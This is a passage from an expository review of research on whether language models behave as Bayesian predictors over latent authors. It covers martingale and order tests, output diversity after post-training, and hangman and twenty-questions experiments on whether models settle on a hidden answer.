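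Matching Bayes' rule after 256 examples is also weak evidence of Bayesian inference, because simple frequency counting then gives almost the same answer. Chlon and colleagues therefore compared the models with a rule that predicts each symbol at its observed frequency. After a single example with four possible symbols, the 7B model was 3.3 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than to this rule. This comparison is a weak test, because the rule gives no probability to symbols that have not yet appeared. If the rule instead adds one to every count, as the Bayesian coin predictor does, the models are about as close to it as to their Bayesian reference.

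The gap from Bayes was larger in harder tasks. When the 7B model had to continue pairs of related numbers, the gap was 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 bits after 100. The effect of order also varied between models. On questions with several passages of evidence, averaging over the order of the passages reduced the loss by 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 0.014 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Another experiment traced order effects to positional information. Restarting the position numbers at the beginning of each example reduced the variation between orders by a factor of 21, though overall predictions became slightly worse. In a control task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. Positional information therefore causes errors when order is irrelevant, but a model trained on ordinary text needs it because the order of sentences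 usually matters.

### Drift in repeated answers

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions. They instructed two post-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, to answer the same question many times in one sequence. At each step they read the probability of every option directly from the model. If the martingale property held, the average probability of each option would stay the same from the first answer onwards.

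On one example question, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. The researchers could shorten this phase by drawing answers from the model with the ordinary question and adding these "seed answers" to the prompt. They also trained the models to match their early predictions to their later ones. Across 50 questions from three benchmarks, both methods reduced the drift, and combining them worked best.

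Llama's answers did not improve once its predictions had settled. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, its long sequences favoured the correct option for 50% of questions, compared with 78% when it answered once in the normal way. With five seed answers, the figure returned to 78%. The drift or the unusual instruction could explain the lower accuracy, but either way the stable distribution differed from the one the model normally used.

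Kim and colleagues suggest that stability comes from feedback, because earlier answers give the model information about its uncertainty. But a program that copies earlier answers, choosing each option in proportion to how often it has already appeared, also keeps its average forecast constant, even if it ignores the question. As the researchers acknowledge, a steady average is therefore necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian prediction here.

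This result limits what we can conclude from the earlier failures. Falck and colleagues found that departures became more frequent as sequences grew longer, whereas this drift occurred mostly at the start. Whether a model passes therefore depends heavily on the task and the prompt.

### Consistency between prior, likelihood and posterior

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested Bayes' rule itself, using ordinary sentences and base models. One of their ten categories concerns a speaker's favourite novelist. The researchers first recorded how probable the model found "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" after "My favourite author is". They then measured how probable it found the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" after each name. Finally, they put that sentence first and measured the probabilities of the two names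 again. Bayes' rule requires:

change in log odds of the names = log [ p(sentence | Austen) / p(sentence | Shakespeare) ]

Each term came from a separate run of the model, so the procedure did not force the two sides to agree. Imran and colleagues compared them in 6,460 cases for models from five families, with up to 14.8 billion parameters. The correlation between the two sides rose from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 in the largest Qwen 2.5 model. Across all the models, this correlation was closely related to the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906).

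Even the larger models were far from exact. The best changed its probabilities in the direction Bayes' rule requires in only 76% of cases. The larger models also changed their probabilities too little. The slope of observed changes against required changes was about 0.3 to 0.5, where exact updating would give 1. At a slope of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 16 multiplies them by less than 4. Noise in the measured likelihoods flattens the slope, so it could account for part of this shortfall. The correlation does not detect uniform under-updating, because a model that always made exactly half the required change would still have a correlation of 1.

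This experiment is the closest of these to author inference, because the latent variable is a trait of the speaker and the evidence is a sentence the speaker might write. It suggests that larger base models combine such evidence more consistently, but that their posteriors over authors may remain too close to their priors.

### Which prior a network learns

A model can also depart from the Bayesian prediction for its training data because it behaves as if it had a different prior. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict numbers generated by a hidden linear rule. Each rule had eight coefficients, and each prompt supplied up to 16 examples. They varied how many different rules the transformers saw during training.

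When trained on up to about 64 rules, the network behaved like a Bayesian predictor limited to those rules, and it did poorly on new ones. With more rules, it began to generalise. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, further training moved it closer to ridge regression, which is the Bayesian solution when every possible rule is a candidate. The network then predicted nearly as well on new rules as the ideal predictor for them, although it would have had a lower training loss if it had followed only the training rules.

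Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian because it departs from Bayes' rule with a prior over only the training tasks, but it is close to Bayesian inference with a broader prior. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, use this point to unify the two behaviours. They compare networks with a memorising predictor, whose prior contains only the training tasks, and a generalising predictor, whose prior covers the whole population those tasks came from. The networks' behaviour shifted between that of the two predictors in linear regression, in a classification task and in predicting draws from urns of coloured balls.

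Their explanation is a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorising gives a lower training loss, but storing many separate tasks requires a more complex solution. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose memorising adds 1,000 bits of complexity and lowers the loss by 0.01 bits per training sequence. The total reduction in loss then matches the added complexity after 100,000 sequences. If doubling the number of tasks doubles the added complexity and halves the reduction per sequence, this takes 400,000 sequences. The trade-off would explain why networks sometimes generalise first and memorise later, and why the switch takes disproportionately longer with more tasks.

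Wurgaft and colleagues turned the idea into a formula, with three adjustable constants, that weights the two predictors by how well each balances loss and complexity. It predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions they had not used for fitting. Aswadi and colleagues later found the same shifts in the posteriors they recovered from generated sequences. In linear regression, however, the posterior they recovered for unfamiliar prompts matched neither predictor, and they could not tell whether the network had departed from both or their method had failed.

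Applied to authors, memorising would mean choosing among particular writers in the corpus, while generalising would mean combining traits to handle new writers. The variety of writers on the web might favour generalising, but this is only an analogy. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a language corpus into tasks or count them.

The Bayesian account is also harder to refute because a defender can explain many surprising predictions by proposing an unusual prior. Tests of order and drift limit this defense because, for exchangeable data, they apply whatever the prior is.

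### Tests that could apply to authors

Prose is not exchangeable. A letter usually begins with a greeting and ends with a signature, and an ideal predictor should assign the reverse order a much lower probability. Even a model that infers its author perfectly will assign different probabilities to the next sentence than to the tenth. The failed coin tests therefore don't directly refute author inference, but they weaken the general claim that language models apply Bayes' rule to any latent variable. They apply more directly to prompts that list independent respondents.

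A predictor is Markov exchangeable if it gives equal probability to any two sequences with the same first letter and the same number of each kind of transition, such as ABAAB and AABAB. If every letter also keeps recurring, then by the Diaconis–Freedman theorem the predictions match Bayesian inference over tables of transition probabilities, like those in Xie and colleagues' theory. Aswadi and colleagues used this theorem to recover posteriors from networks trained on sequences it covers, but it is unknown whether the method works for language models. Prose depends on much more than the previous word, so a table of transitions would describe an author very incompletely.

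A martingale test for prose must also be one that a model can fail. If the model samples from its own probabilities, the probability that a text will end with the words "by a student" stays constant on average whether or not the model infers an author, because the probability of a future event always equals the average of its later probabilities.

A meaningful test needs a separate way to measure the model's estimate of who the author is. A researcher could add "The writer of this text is a" to a copy of the text after each sentence and record the probability of "student" as the next word. If that probability is 0.30 at the prompt, its average over many continuations should still be 0.30 one sentence later. An average of 0.40 would show that the model's own writing shifts its stated estimate without any outside evidence. The result would be easiest to interpret if the continuations were sampled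 at a temperature of 1 and the added words were equally natural after any author's text.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, have already applied a test of this kind to reasoning. They had six post-trained models reason about forecasting questions, debates over values and decisions on academic papers. A separate model judged how strongly each response supported a claim at successive steps. The Martingale Score is the slope β₁ in

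change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief

The score should be zero for a Bayesian reasoner, whose current belief does not predict the direction of its next change. It was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups that used step-by-step reasoning, so stronger beliefs tended to become stronger. On questions about values it averaged 0.10, so a belief 10 percentage points higher rose by about 1 point more per step. Random errors in the judge's ratings would tend to push the score below zero, so they are unlikely to explain the positive scores. A model could entrench its estimate of an author in the same way, but these scores come from opinions expressed by post-trained assistants.

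Order tests could still be useful for separate texts by one writer. If a prompt contains five unrelated product reviews by the same person, with nothing to indicate when each appeared, shuffling them should leave the posterior over authors unchanged. Chlon and colleagues' method could then express any change as a loss in bits. Researchers could also adapt Imran and colleagues' design by measuring the probability of a byline, the probability of a text given that byline, and the probability of the byline given the text.

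### Behaving as if Bayesian and computing a posterior

A predictor can follow Bayes' rule exactly without computing a posterior. For example, a predictor that uses the coin rule (h + 1) / (n + 2) needs only two counts and simple arithmetic, and it never represents how probable each bias is.

Chlon and colleagues looked inside Qwen2.5-7B for the information such a rule needs. A linear function of the network's internal state recovered the number of flips and the number of heads almost perfectly (R² = 0.9998). To test whether the network used this information, they copied part of the internal state from a run on one set of flips into a run on another. At one layer, this restored 88% of the difference between the two predictions, while copying a random part of the same size had almost no effect. The network therefore uses something close to the counts, which are sufficient for either Bayesian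 prediction or a simple frequency rule.

Evidence that a network computes an author posterior would have to show that its internal state holds graded weights for several authors, even when one is clearly ahead. It would also have to show that each new sentence changes those weights by the amount Bayes' rule requires, and that altering the weights changes later predictions as the rule requires. Andreas showed part of this in the small encyclopedia network, where changing the internal state changed which type of author it wrote as. A large model might instead combine many learned associations between styles and words. An author posterior could still summarize its predictions well, even if nothing in its internal state corresponded to one.

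## What models write when the prompt says almost nothing

Sampling many continuations of the same uninformative prompt gives some evidence about a model's prior over authors. The continuations should differ in voice, subject and opinion if the prior is spread across a broad mixture of authors, and sound much the same if it is concentrated on a single default writer.

A reader can identify only the implied author of such texts, which is literary theorists' term for the person suggested by a text's vocabulary and devices. This person may differ from both the real author and the narrator. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) applied the idea to 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models. It reports that successive versions of GPT-3 showed increasing mode collapse, a loss of variety that left them unable to write from a range of perspectives. Early models had incoherent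 personalities, which made them awkward in conversation but useful for sampling stories from different points of view. The study attributes the change to alignment training, although successive versions of a commercial model may differ in other ways.

### Openings without a subject

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models 36 short openings that name no subject. The openings came in six styles, with examples such as "Actually,", "Let's break this down.", "This article presents," and bare punctuation. Each model wrote 16,000 continuations, for a total of 256,000. They left out the chat template, the formatting that marks the next turn as the assistant's. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the 16 models, then labelled the subject of each text.

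The texts were labeled by subject, and 123 subjects had at least 50 texts each, from cooking and law to archaeology. But each family of models had strong preferences.

| Model family | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Characteristic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 51.7% | Under 0.05% | Algorithm problems |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.7% | 2.6% | Multiple-choice exam questions |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | Religious text |
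| Llama (Meta) | Lowest of the four | 1.9% | Literature, psychology and philosophy |

A simple classifier identified the family from a single text 80% of the time. The preferences also held when two other models labelled a sample of the texts, although all three labellers agreed on only 63% of individual texts.

With a chat template, the models often responded to the same openings with a short question, such as "What would you like to think through step by step?" Each model's weights were the same with and without the template, so the format alone made it respond as the assistant.

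Even without the template, the models sometimes wrote like assistants. About 7% of the texts became loops repeating one phrase, and these loops often contained stock assistant expressions such as "feel free to" and "let me know". Four such expressions appeared in 28% of Qwen's loops and 27% of GPT-OSS's, but in under 1% of DeepSeek's.

### Why subjects do not identify authors

A columnist who writes equally often about eight subjects produces 3 bits of entropy over subjects, although there is only one author. Eight equally likely programmers who write only about code produce 3 bits over authors and none over subjects. The breadth of subjects that Kwon and Zou found could therefore come from a few versatile writers, and the concentration in GPT-OSS could come from many programmers.

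Texts on the same subject can also imply very different authors. Kwon and Zou had another model rate the difficulty of the technical texts. It rated 68% of GPT-OSS's programming texts as advanced or expert, compared with 28% of Llama's. In one published GPT-OSS sample, the writer tries to recall which competition a problem came from, considers an approach and sketches a plan. The text resembles a reasoning model's working notes more than a page from a programming website.

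Some openings were also more neutral than others. Conversational phrases and bare punctuation led mostly to mathematics and programming, while openings like "This article presents," led more often to medicine and biology. A model that infers the genre of a text should behave this way. But it means results pooled over all 36 openings overstate how varied the texts are after any one of them. If one opening always led to algebra and another to biology, the pooled texts would have 1 bit of entropy over subjects, even though the texts after each opening had none.

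The sampling method has the opposite effect. Kwon and Zou used a temperature of 1 but added top-p sampling with p set to 0.9. At each step, the program keeps the smallest set of most probable words whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9, and draws only from that set. Suppose writer A has a weight of 0.92 and always starts with the word x, while writer B has a weight of 0.08 and always starts with y. The author entropy is 0.40 bits, but x alone exceeds the threshold, so B's text never appears in the samples.

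The trimming happens at every step. If it removes 5% of the probability each time, the 20-word texts that can still appear account for only 36% of the model's original probability. Texts by writers with unusual vocabularies lose the most probability, so even 256,000 samples are a poor guide to rare authors.

### Base and post-trained models in the same conversations

All 16 models in that study were post-trained, so its results do not show what a base model would write. Kang and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions. Both versions wrote a human speaker's next message in conversations from Reddit, two collections of human-AI chats (WildChat and LMSYS), and two sets of task-oriented dialogues. Each model wrote eight continuations of every conversation.

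The researchers compared the model's messages with the human ones using a score called MAUVE. A separate network converts every message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The method then sorts the embeddings into clusters and compares how the human and model messages are spread over them. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it falls if the model misses kinds of message that people write or produces kinds that people rarely write. On Reddit and the two chat collections, base models with more than 10 billion parameters scored 0.95 to 0.97.

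The second comparison sets a model's average log loss on human messages against its average log loss on its own messages. The two would be equal if the model's distribution matched the human one exactly. The loss on its own messages estimates the per-token entropy of the model's distribution, which Kang and colleagues call self-entropy.

For variety within one conversation, they used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct messages a set contains. It starts from a table of the similarity between every pair of messages. With λ₁, λ₂ and so on standing for the eigenvalues of that table, scaled to add up to 1, the score is

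Vendi = exp(− sum of λ × ln λ)

Eight identical messages would score 1, and eight with no similarity would score 8. The table gives the Reddit results for the larger models, with the published perplexities converted to bits.

| Model | MAUVE | Loss on human text (bits per token) | Loss on own text (bits per token) | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B, base | 0.97 | 3.42 | 4.11 | 6.2 |
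| Mistral-Small-24B, post-trained | 0.90 | 3.75 | 3.38 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.97 | 3.69 | 4.04 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, post-trained | 0.77 | 5.01 | 1.47 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.96 | 3.73 | 4.40 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.78 | 6.43 | 1.72 | 3.3 |

The post-trained Qwen models assigned very high probability to their own messages and very low probability to human ones, as one would expect if a model had put most of its weight on a narrow range of writing. The post-trained Mistral model changed much less, so the size of the effect depends on how a developer trains the model.

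The base models differed from people in the other direction. Kang and colleagues describe these models' losses on human text and on model-written text as nearly equal, but the loss on the models' own text was 0.35 to 0.69 bits higher. Since the average loss on human text is at least the entropy of that text, the base models' distributions seem more spread out than the human one. Part of the gap may instead come from differences in message length, or from training data that included some of the Reddit threads, which would lower the loss on human text.

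Like the Vendi score, other measures show less variety after post-training. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences the eight continuations share. For the larger models on Reddit, it rose from between 0.01 and 0.02 before post-training to between 0.08 and 0.31 afterwards. A related score for similarity in meaning rose from about 0.48 to between 0.56 and 0.65. These figures probably understate the loss of variety, because the researchers removed exact duplicates before calculating them.

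The results are less consistent outside Reddit. In WildChat, the post-trained versions of Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B also had a higher loss on their own text than on human text. In the task-oriented dialogues, base models scored only 0.46 to 0.71 on MAUVE, and on one of the two sets the post-trained Qwen2.5-14B scored higher than its base version (0.75 versus 0.71).

The two versions also received different prompts. A base model received a plain transcript that ended with the speaker's label, while a post-trained model received an instruction to continue as the user. Some of the difference may come from the instruction rather than the training.

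These scores also don't directly measure the author posterior. MAUVE pools messages from about a thousand conversations, so a model that assigned only one writer to each conversation could still score well if the writers varied enough between conversations. The Vendi score is computed within a single conversation, but one person could write eight different replies. Each conversation had only one real human reply, so there is no human Vendi score for comparison. Earlier messages in the conversations also gave the model some information about the speaker. The experiments give good evidence that post-training narrows what a model writes, but only indirect evidence about how widely a base model's posterior is spread across authors.

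### Similar answers from different models

Different models can also write similar responses. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each of more than 70 models to 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. They compared the responses using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses was 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word. When 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, the responses formed two visible groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

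Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. The original study compared the similarity of responses to the same request with that of responses to different requests, which was typically about 0.11. Any two answers to the same request would exceed that level. Even when two responses to one request expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, their similarity was typically 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

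The re-examination also revised the finding about metaphors. Of the responses from 43 of the original models, 90% compared time to a river and only 3% compared it to weaving. The rest used a variety of less common images. Rivers appeared in about 80% of a new set of responses from 15 models.

A broad mixture of writers could produce a concentration of 90%, as could a default writer. If 100 writers are equally likely and 90 of them would choose the river, the author entropy is 6.64 bits before the metaphor and 6.49 bits after the word "river" appears, so the most common answer barely narrows down who wrote it. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and the models may simply choose it as often as people do. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected that language models had written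 most of the submissions.

The models can still produce other answers when the prompt changes. Kwon and Zou repeated the metaphor request with 14 models, with and without a chat template. With the template, the models mostly compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, they also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. Schaeffer and colleagues kept the template but reworded the request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Across 12 topics, the most effective rewordings cut the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

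These models may share many ideas, but they differ in style. In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) compared essays by six models from an existing 2024 collection with new essays by six more recent models. They argue that each model has something like an idiolect, one person's habitual way of using a language. In essays on health misinformation, Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 30,600 contractions per million words, while GPT-5.4 Mini used about 1,200. They also plotted the models by how often they used 150 common words. Two new runs of an older model, Mistral-7B, fell at almost the same point, close to the original.

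This stability suggests that each model has a default writer, but it does not rule out a mixture of writers. Each point on the plot represented 10,000 words, or roughly 8 to 33 essays, depending on the model's typical essay length. A model that wrote half its essays in a chatty voice and half in a formal one would have a stable average over that many essays. The researchers also used a temperature of 0.5, which makes any model more consistent.

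Style reportedly varied less within a model's output than within the work of one human writer, which is harder to explain if the model is sampling from a broad mixture of writers. But the human texts were forum posts and news articles rather than answers to the same prompts. A stronger test would compare single essays and check whether they fall into separate groups.

### Inherited skew or later collapse

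GPT-OSS may write so much about programming because its original corpus contains a great deal of programming text, in which case its prior accurately reflects a skewed corpus. Or later training may have made the model produce programming text more often than it appears in that corpus. The table uses invented numbers for the share of programming text after a neutral opening.

| Source of the skew | In the corpus | From the base model | From the post-trained model |
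|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Errors in pretraining | 5% | 27% | 27% |
| Post-training | 5% | 5% | 27% |

Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the similarity they found comes from the original corpus, from alignment, or from models being trained on one another's text. The post-trained model behaves the same way in all three cases, so its output alone can't identify the cause.

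Comparing a base model with its corpus can show whether pretraining reproduced the skew. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, a study of 92 base models. They gave each model only the marker that begins a text, sampled 5,000 to 10,000 texts at a temperature of 1, and classified them by type, such as web pages, code, books or academic writing. Among models with documented corpora, the share of web text in the output had a correlation of 0.92 with the share in the training data. Stylistic features, such as sentence length, matched less well.

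This high correlation is good evidence that base models roughly inherit the mix of sources in their corpora. It is weaker evidence about authors, because a model could reproduce the right share of web pages while writing them all in a similar voice. The correlation also doesn't show that the shares are equal, since it would still be perfect for code if every model wrote half as much code as its corpus contained.

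*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) compared the output of post-trained models with human source data. Even at a temperature of 1.5, where the quality of the text had fallen noticeably, the output was still much less diverse than the source data. Some topics had also become rarer, including a group marked by words such as "killer" and "killed", which the study suggests alignment training may have suppressed. This shift towards safer topics suggests that post-training is the cause, but ruling out errors in pretraining would require a comparison with the base models.

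In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed one base model, Olmo 3 7B, through several kinds of post-training. All the later versions share the base model's original corpus, so any change between versions must come from post-training. At each stage the researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

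| Version | After training on example responses | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | 93% |

The figures give the share of the base model's diversity that remained. RL-Zero kept nearly all of that diversity, so reinforcement learning does not always cause a collapse. In the Think version, most of the loss came from training on example responses. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another, accounted for a larger share of the loss in the Instruct version. Turning off the reasoning step in the Think version did not restore the lost diversity.

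Some of this lost variety came from wrong answers, which training is supposed to remove, rather than from plausible writers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained in one programming test and 83% in a test of following instructions. Creative writing has no wrong answers in this sense, yet the effective number of distinct stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. An AI judge still preferred the stories written after training more than 97% of the time.

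The Think version's early loss of variety also blurs the distinction between a faithful prior and a collapse. Unlike preference training, this stage gives the model a corpus to match, and it typically uses log loss, as pretraining does. The corpus was 2.3 million example responses from only two other models. A predictor that fitted these examples perfectly would write like a mixture of those two models. It would have collapsed relative to the web but would be faithful to its latest corpus, like the small networks that Arora and colleagues trained further on a single concept.

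An assistant-like voice in a base model could also come from chatbot text in its training data. If a web corpus contains many pages written by chatbots, a model that predicts it accurately should give the assistant a large weight as a possible author. Olmo 3's training data and intermediate versions are public, so a researcher could test for this. Running the 36 neutral openings on every version, at a temperature of 1 and without top-p trimming, would show when each preference appears. Searching the training data for the same openings would show which kinds of writer used them.

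## Whether a model settles on an answer before writing it

A continuation doesn't reveal which topic, answer or author a model has settled on until the words that identify it appear. The model may have settled earlier, in its internal state, or left the choice open until the program sampled those words. Finished texts alone can't distinguish these possibilities, because an ideal predictor produces the same texts either way. Researchers have therefore generated new continuations from an earlier point in a text, or examined the network's internal state.

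### The twenty-questions argument

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, considered a game in which a chatbot has to think of the object. The human player gives up and asks what it was, and the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. Shanahan and colleagues argue that if the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which could not happen if it had fixed an object at the start. On their account, the model keeps a set of possible objects, and each answer removes those that don't fit.

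Apart from small rounding errors, the weights and the text so far determine a network's internal state, and randomness enters only when the program draws a word. Every regeneration therefore starts from the same internal state. If that state held one particular object and the model used it to reply, the object would be the same each time.

Agreement between regenerated reveals proves much less than disagreement. If a model names a lamp in 90% of its reveals, two reveals will agree at least 81% of the time, even if nothing fixed the choice beforehand. At a temperature of 0, the program always takes the most likely word, so all the reveals agree.

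Tufino (2026), in *Demystifying the oracle*, turned the argument into a classroom exercise with ten questions. In the published example, Gemini 2.5 Flash first described its object as man-made and relatively small, and the game ended with a lamp. The player then went back to the size question and sampled the reply 16 times, getting 14 yeses and 2 noes. After a no, the model described an object that had four wheels and transported people, and the game ended with a car. Someone thinking of a lamp could answer the vague size question either way, but would not say that a lamp transports people.

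*There is no one there*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a version of this test that works at a temperature of 0 because it changes the question instead of resampling the answer. A Mistral model said it had secretly chosen a number between 1 and 100. Its answer to one first question implied a number above 50, but its answer to a different question asked in its place implied 50 or below. Claude Opus 4.6 was inconsistent in the same way.

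One reader of the essay pointed out that sampling words is the model's only source of randomness, so a model that isn't allowed to write the number down can't choose one at random. It could still choose by a fixed rule, store the number in its internal state while writing "I have chosen", and use it later. Transformers can access earlier internal states, so these models may be capable of this, even though the results show that they did not do it. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a model with hidden notes could write the number there.

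Shanahan and colleagues extend the argument from objects to roles. They describe a model as keeping a set of possible characters that narrows as the conversation continues, without ever committing to one. They offer this as an analogy, report no experiment on characters, and take no position on whether a network represents them internally. They are mainly concerned with base models, although their example of a player is ChatGPT.

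### Consistency without a secret

A model can answer questions about a secret word consistently even if it never chose one. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025) told models to choose a secret noun from a list of 80 to 100 and answer up to 20 questions about it. A model lost only if it contradicted an earlier answer. Gemini 2.0 Pro won 95.5% of games and Flash-Lite won 82.5%. All the earlier answers were in the prompt, so checking each new answer against them would have been enough to win.

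Contradictions are also hard to interpret. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, told GPT-4o to imagine an object and asked up to 250 questions comparing its weight, length and other properties with those of familiar things. The model contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games, and still contradicted itself in 158 when every question stated which object it was meant to have in mind. So most of the contradictions may have had little to do with whether the model had settled on an object.

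A reader of the LessWrong essay suggested checking whether answers across many alternative conversations fit a single stable set of odds over the numbers. Huang and colleagues had already run such a test on 17 models. Each conversation began with a request to think of a number from 1 to 10 and a prewritten reply saying the model had done so. The researchers then asked whether it was a particular number, testing one number per conversation and asking about each number 200 times. An honest player who picks 7 in 30% of games also says yes to 7 in 30% of games, so the ten rates of "yes" add up to 1.

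The total was 0 for seven models, because they always said no, and about 0.2 or less for five more. Only three came within 0.2 of the correct total. One of these was a version of GPT-4o, whose total was 1.09 with ten numbers to choose from. But its total was 2.18 with three numbers and 0.08 with twenty, so the result for ten looks like a coincidence.

A total of 1 would not have shown that a model had picked a number, because a predictor that picks nothing also reaches 1 if it says yes to each number as often as human players choose it. The models that always said no therefore behaved neither like a player who had picked a number nor like an ideal mixture of such players. These models were all post-trained, so base models might do better.

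### The hangman test

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested whether a model's answers agree on one particular secret. In hangman, the host chooses a word and shows where each correctly guessed letter belongs. After four turns with a model as host, the researchers split the conversation into branches. In one they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates included the revealed word, and all were meant to fit the letters so far. The model passed if it said yes only to the revealed word and had not already given it away.

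In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness and answered questions about symptoms. The researchers tested two sizes of GPT-OSS and two of Qwen3, and ran 50 games of each task for each combination of model and memory design. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates among the four models. For the two designs with private notes, the rates are for the version that rewrites the notes in full.

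| Memory available to the model | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes, updated when the model chooses | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| Private notes, updated every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The existing memory systems retrieve or summarise earlier messages. In the published hangman examples, they stored the rules and the guessed letters but not the word, which had never appeared in a message. Private notes solved this and typically took up fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the length of the full reasoning. Qwen3-32B's low scores in the illness task had a different cause, as the model tended to reveal its illness during the conversation.

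A model that had not settled on an answer would still pass 8% of the time at a temperature of 1 if it gave each of the five candidates a probability of 0.2 in every branch. At a temperature of 0.3, which these experiments used, it would say yes to any given candidate about 1% of the time and would usually reject all five, which is how GPT-OSS-20B typically failed. GPT-OSS-120B often confirmed several words in the same game of hangman. A player who had chosen a word would not normally do that, and neither would a model answering with these probabilities.

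The models that were given only the visible conversation may well have chosen a word and then lost it, because the set-up discarded their reasoning after every turn. Baldelli and colleagues observed this in the commercial version of Gemini 3. Its reasoning summary gave the chosen word as "GALAXY", but when the player asked about the letter A, the next summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and the model replied that there was no A.

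Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no agent can keep a secret both hidden and consistent if its replies depend only on the visible conversation. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "planet" and "puzzle", and the player guesses the letter Z. The correct reply is yes if the secret is "puzzle" and no if it is "planet", but the agent's distribution over replies is the same in both cases.

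The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word after the same conversation. It doesn't apply to an agent that uses "planet" in every game, because that agent can work out the same word again on each turn. The models did favour certain words when they revealed their secrets, including "planet" for GPT-OSS-120B and "python" for GPT-OSS-20B. But without private memory, they rarely gave consistent answers about any word. Evidently, a model can strongly favour one word when asked for the secret without basing its answers to other questions on that word.

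### Low entropy and choice of topic

G. and Lindsey found that entropy drops when post-trained models continue their own text, and this drop can be very large. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median next-word entropy was 0.02 nats (0.03 bits) on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats (2.5 bits) on web text. The web text had no chat formatting, so the comparison combines the effects of authorship and format.

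To separate these effects, G. and Lindsey had five post-trained models answer the same 20 questions and then read one another's answers in the same format. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This was still true when all five answered as pirates or as scientists, so the effect doesn't require the ordinary Assistant character. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. In OLMo-3-32B, the gap first appeared after training on example responses, and only in the Assistant's turn. Preference training then extended it to other formats.

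A model's word-to-word entropy can be low even if the model had not settled the content of its reply in advance. Suppose the first word of a reply determines which of four equally likely topics it covers, and the next 99 words follow with certainty. The median entropy per word is 0, but the topic was open until the model wrote the first word.

G. and Lindsey therefore tested the choice of topic separately. They wrote eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each from a base model and its post-trained version at temperature 1. For every request, the post-trained model chose its most common topic more often than the base model did, and it covered fewer topics overall. They take this as evidence that the post-trained model settles on a topic before writing its first word.

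That conclusion has a limit, because all 50 replies in the regeneration test start from the same internal state at the end of the prompt. If 40 of them discuss pizza and 10 discuss sushi, that state can't have fixed the topic. It can only have made pizza more likely, leaving 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the topic. We can say a model has settled on a topic by the end of the prompt only to the extent that its replies agree.

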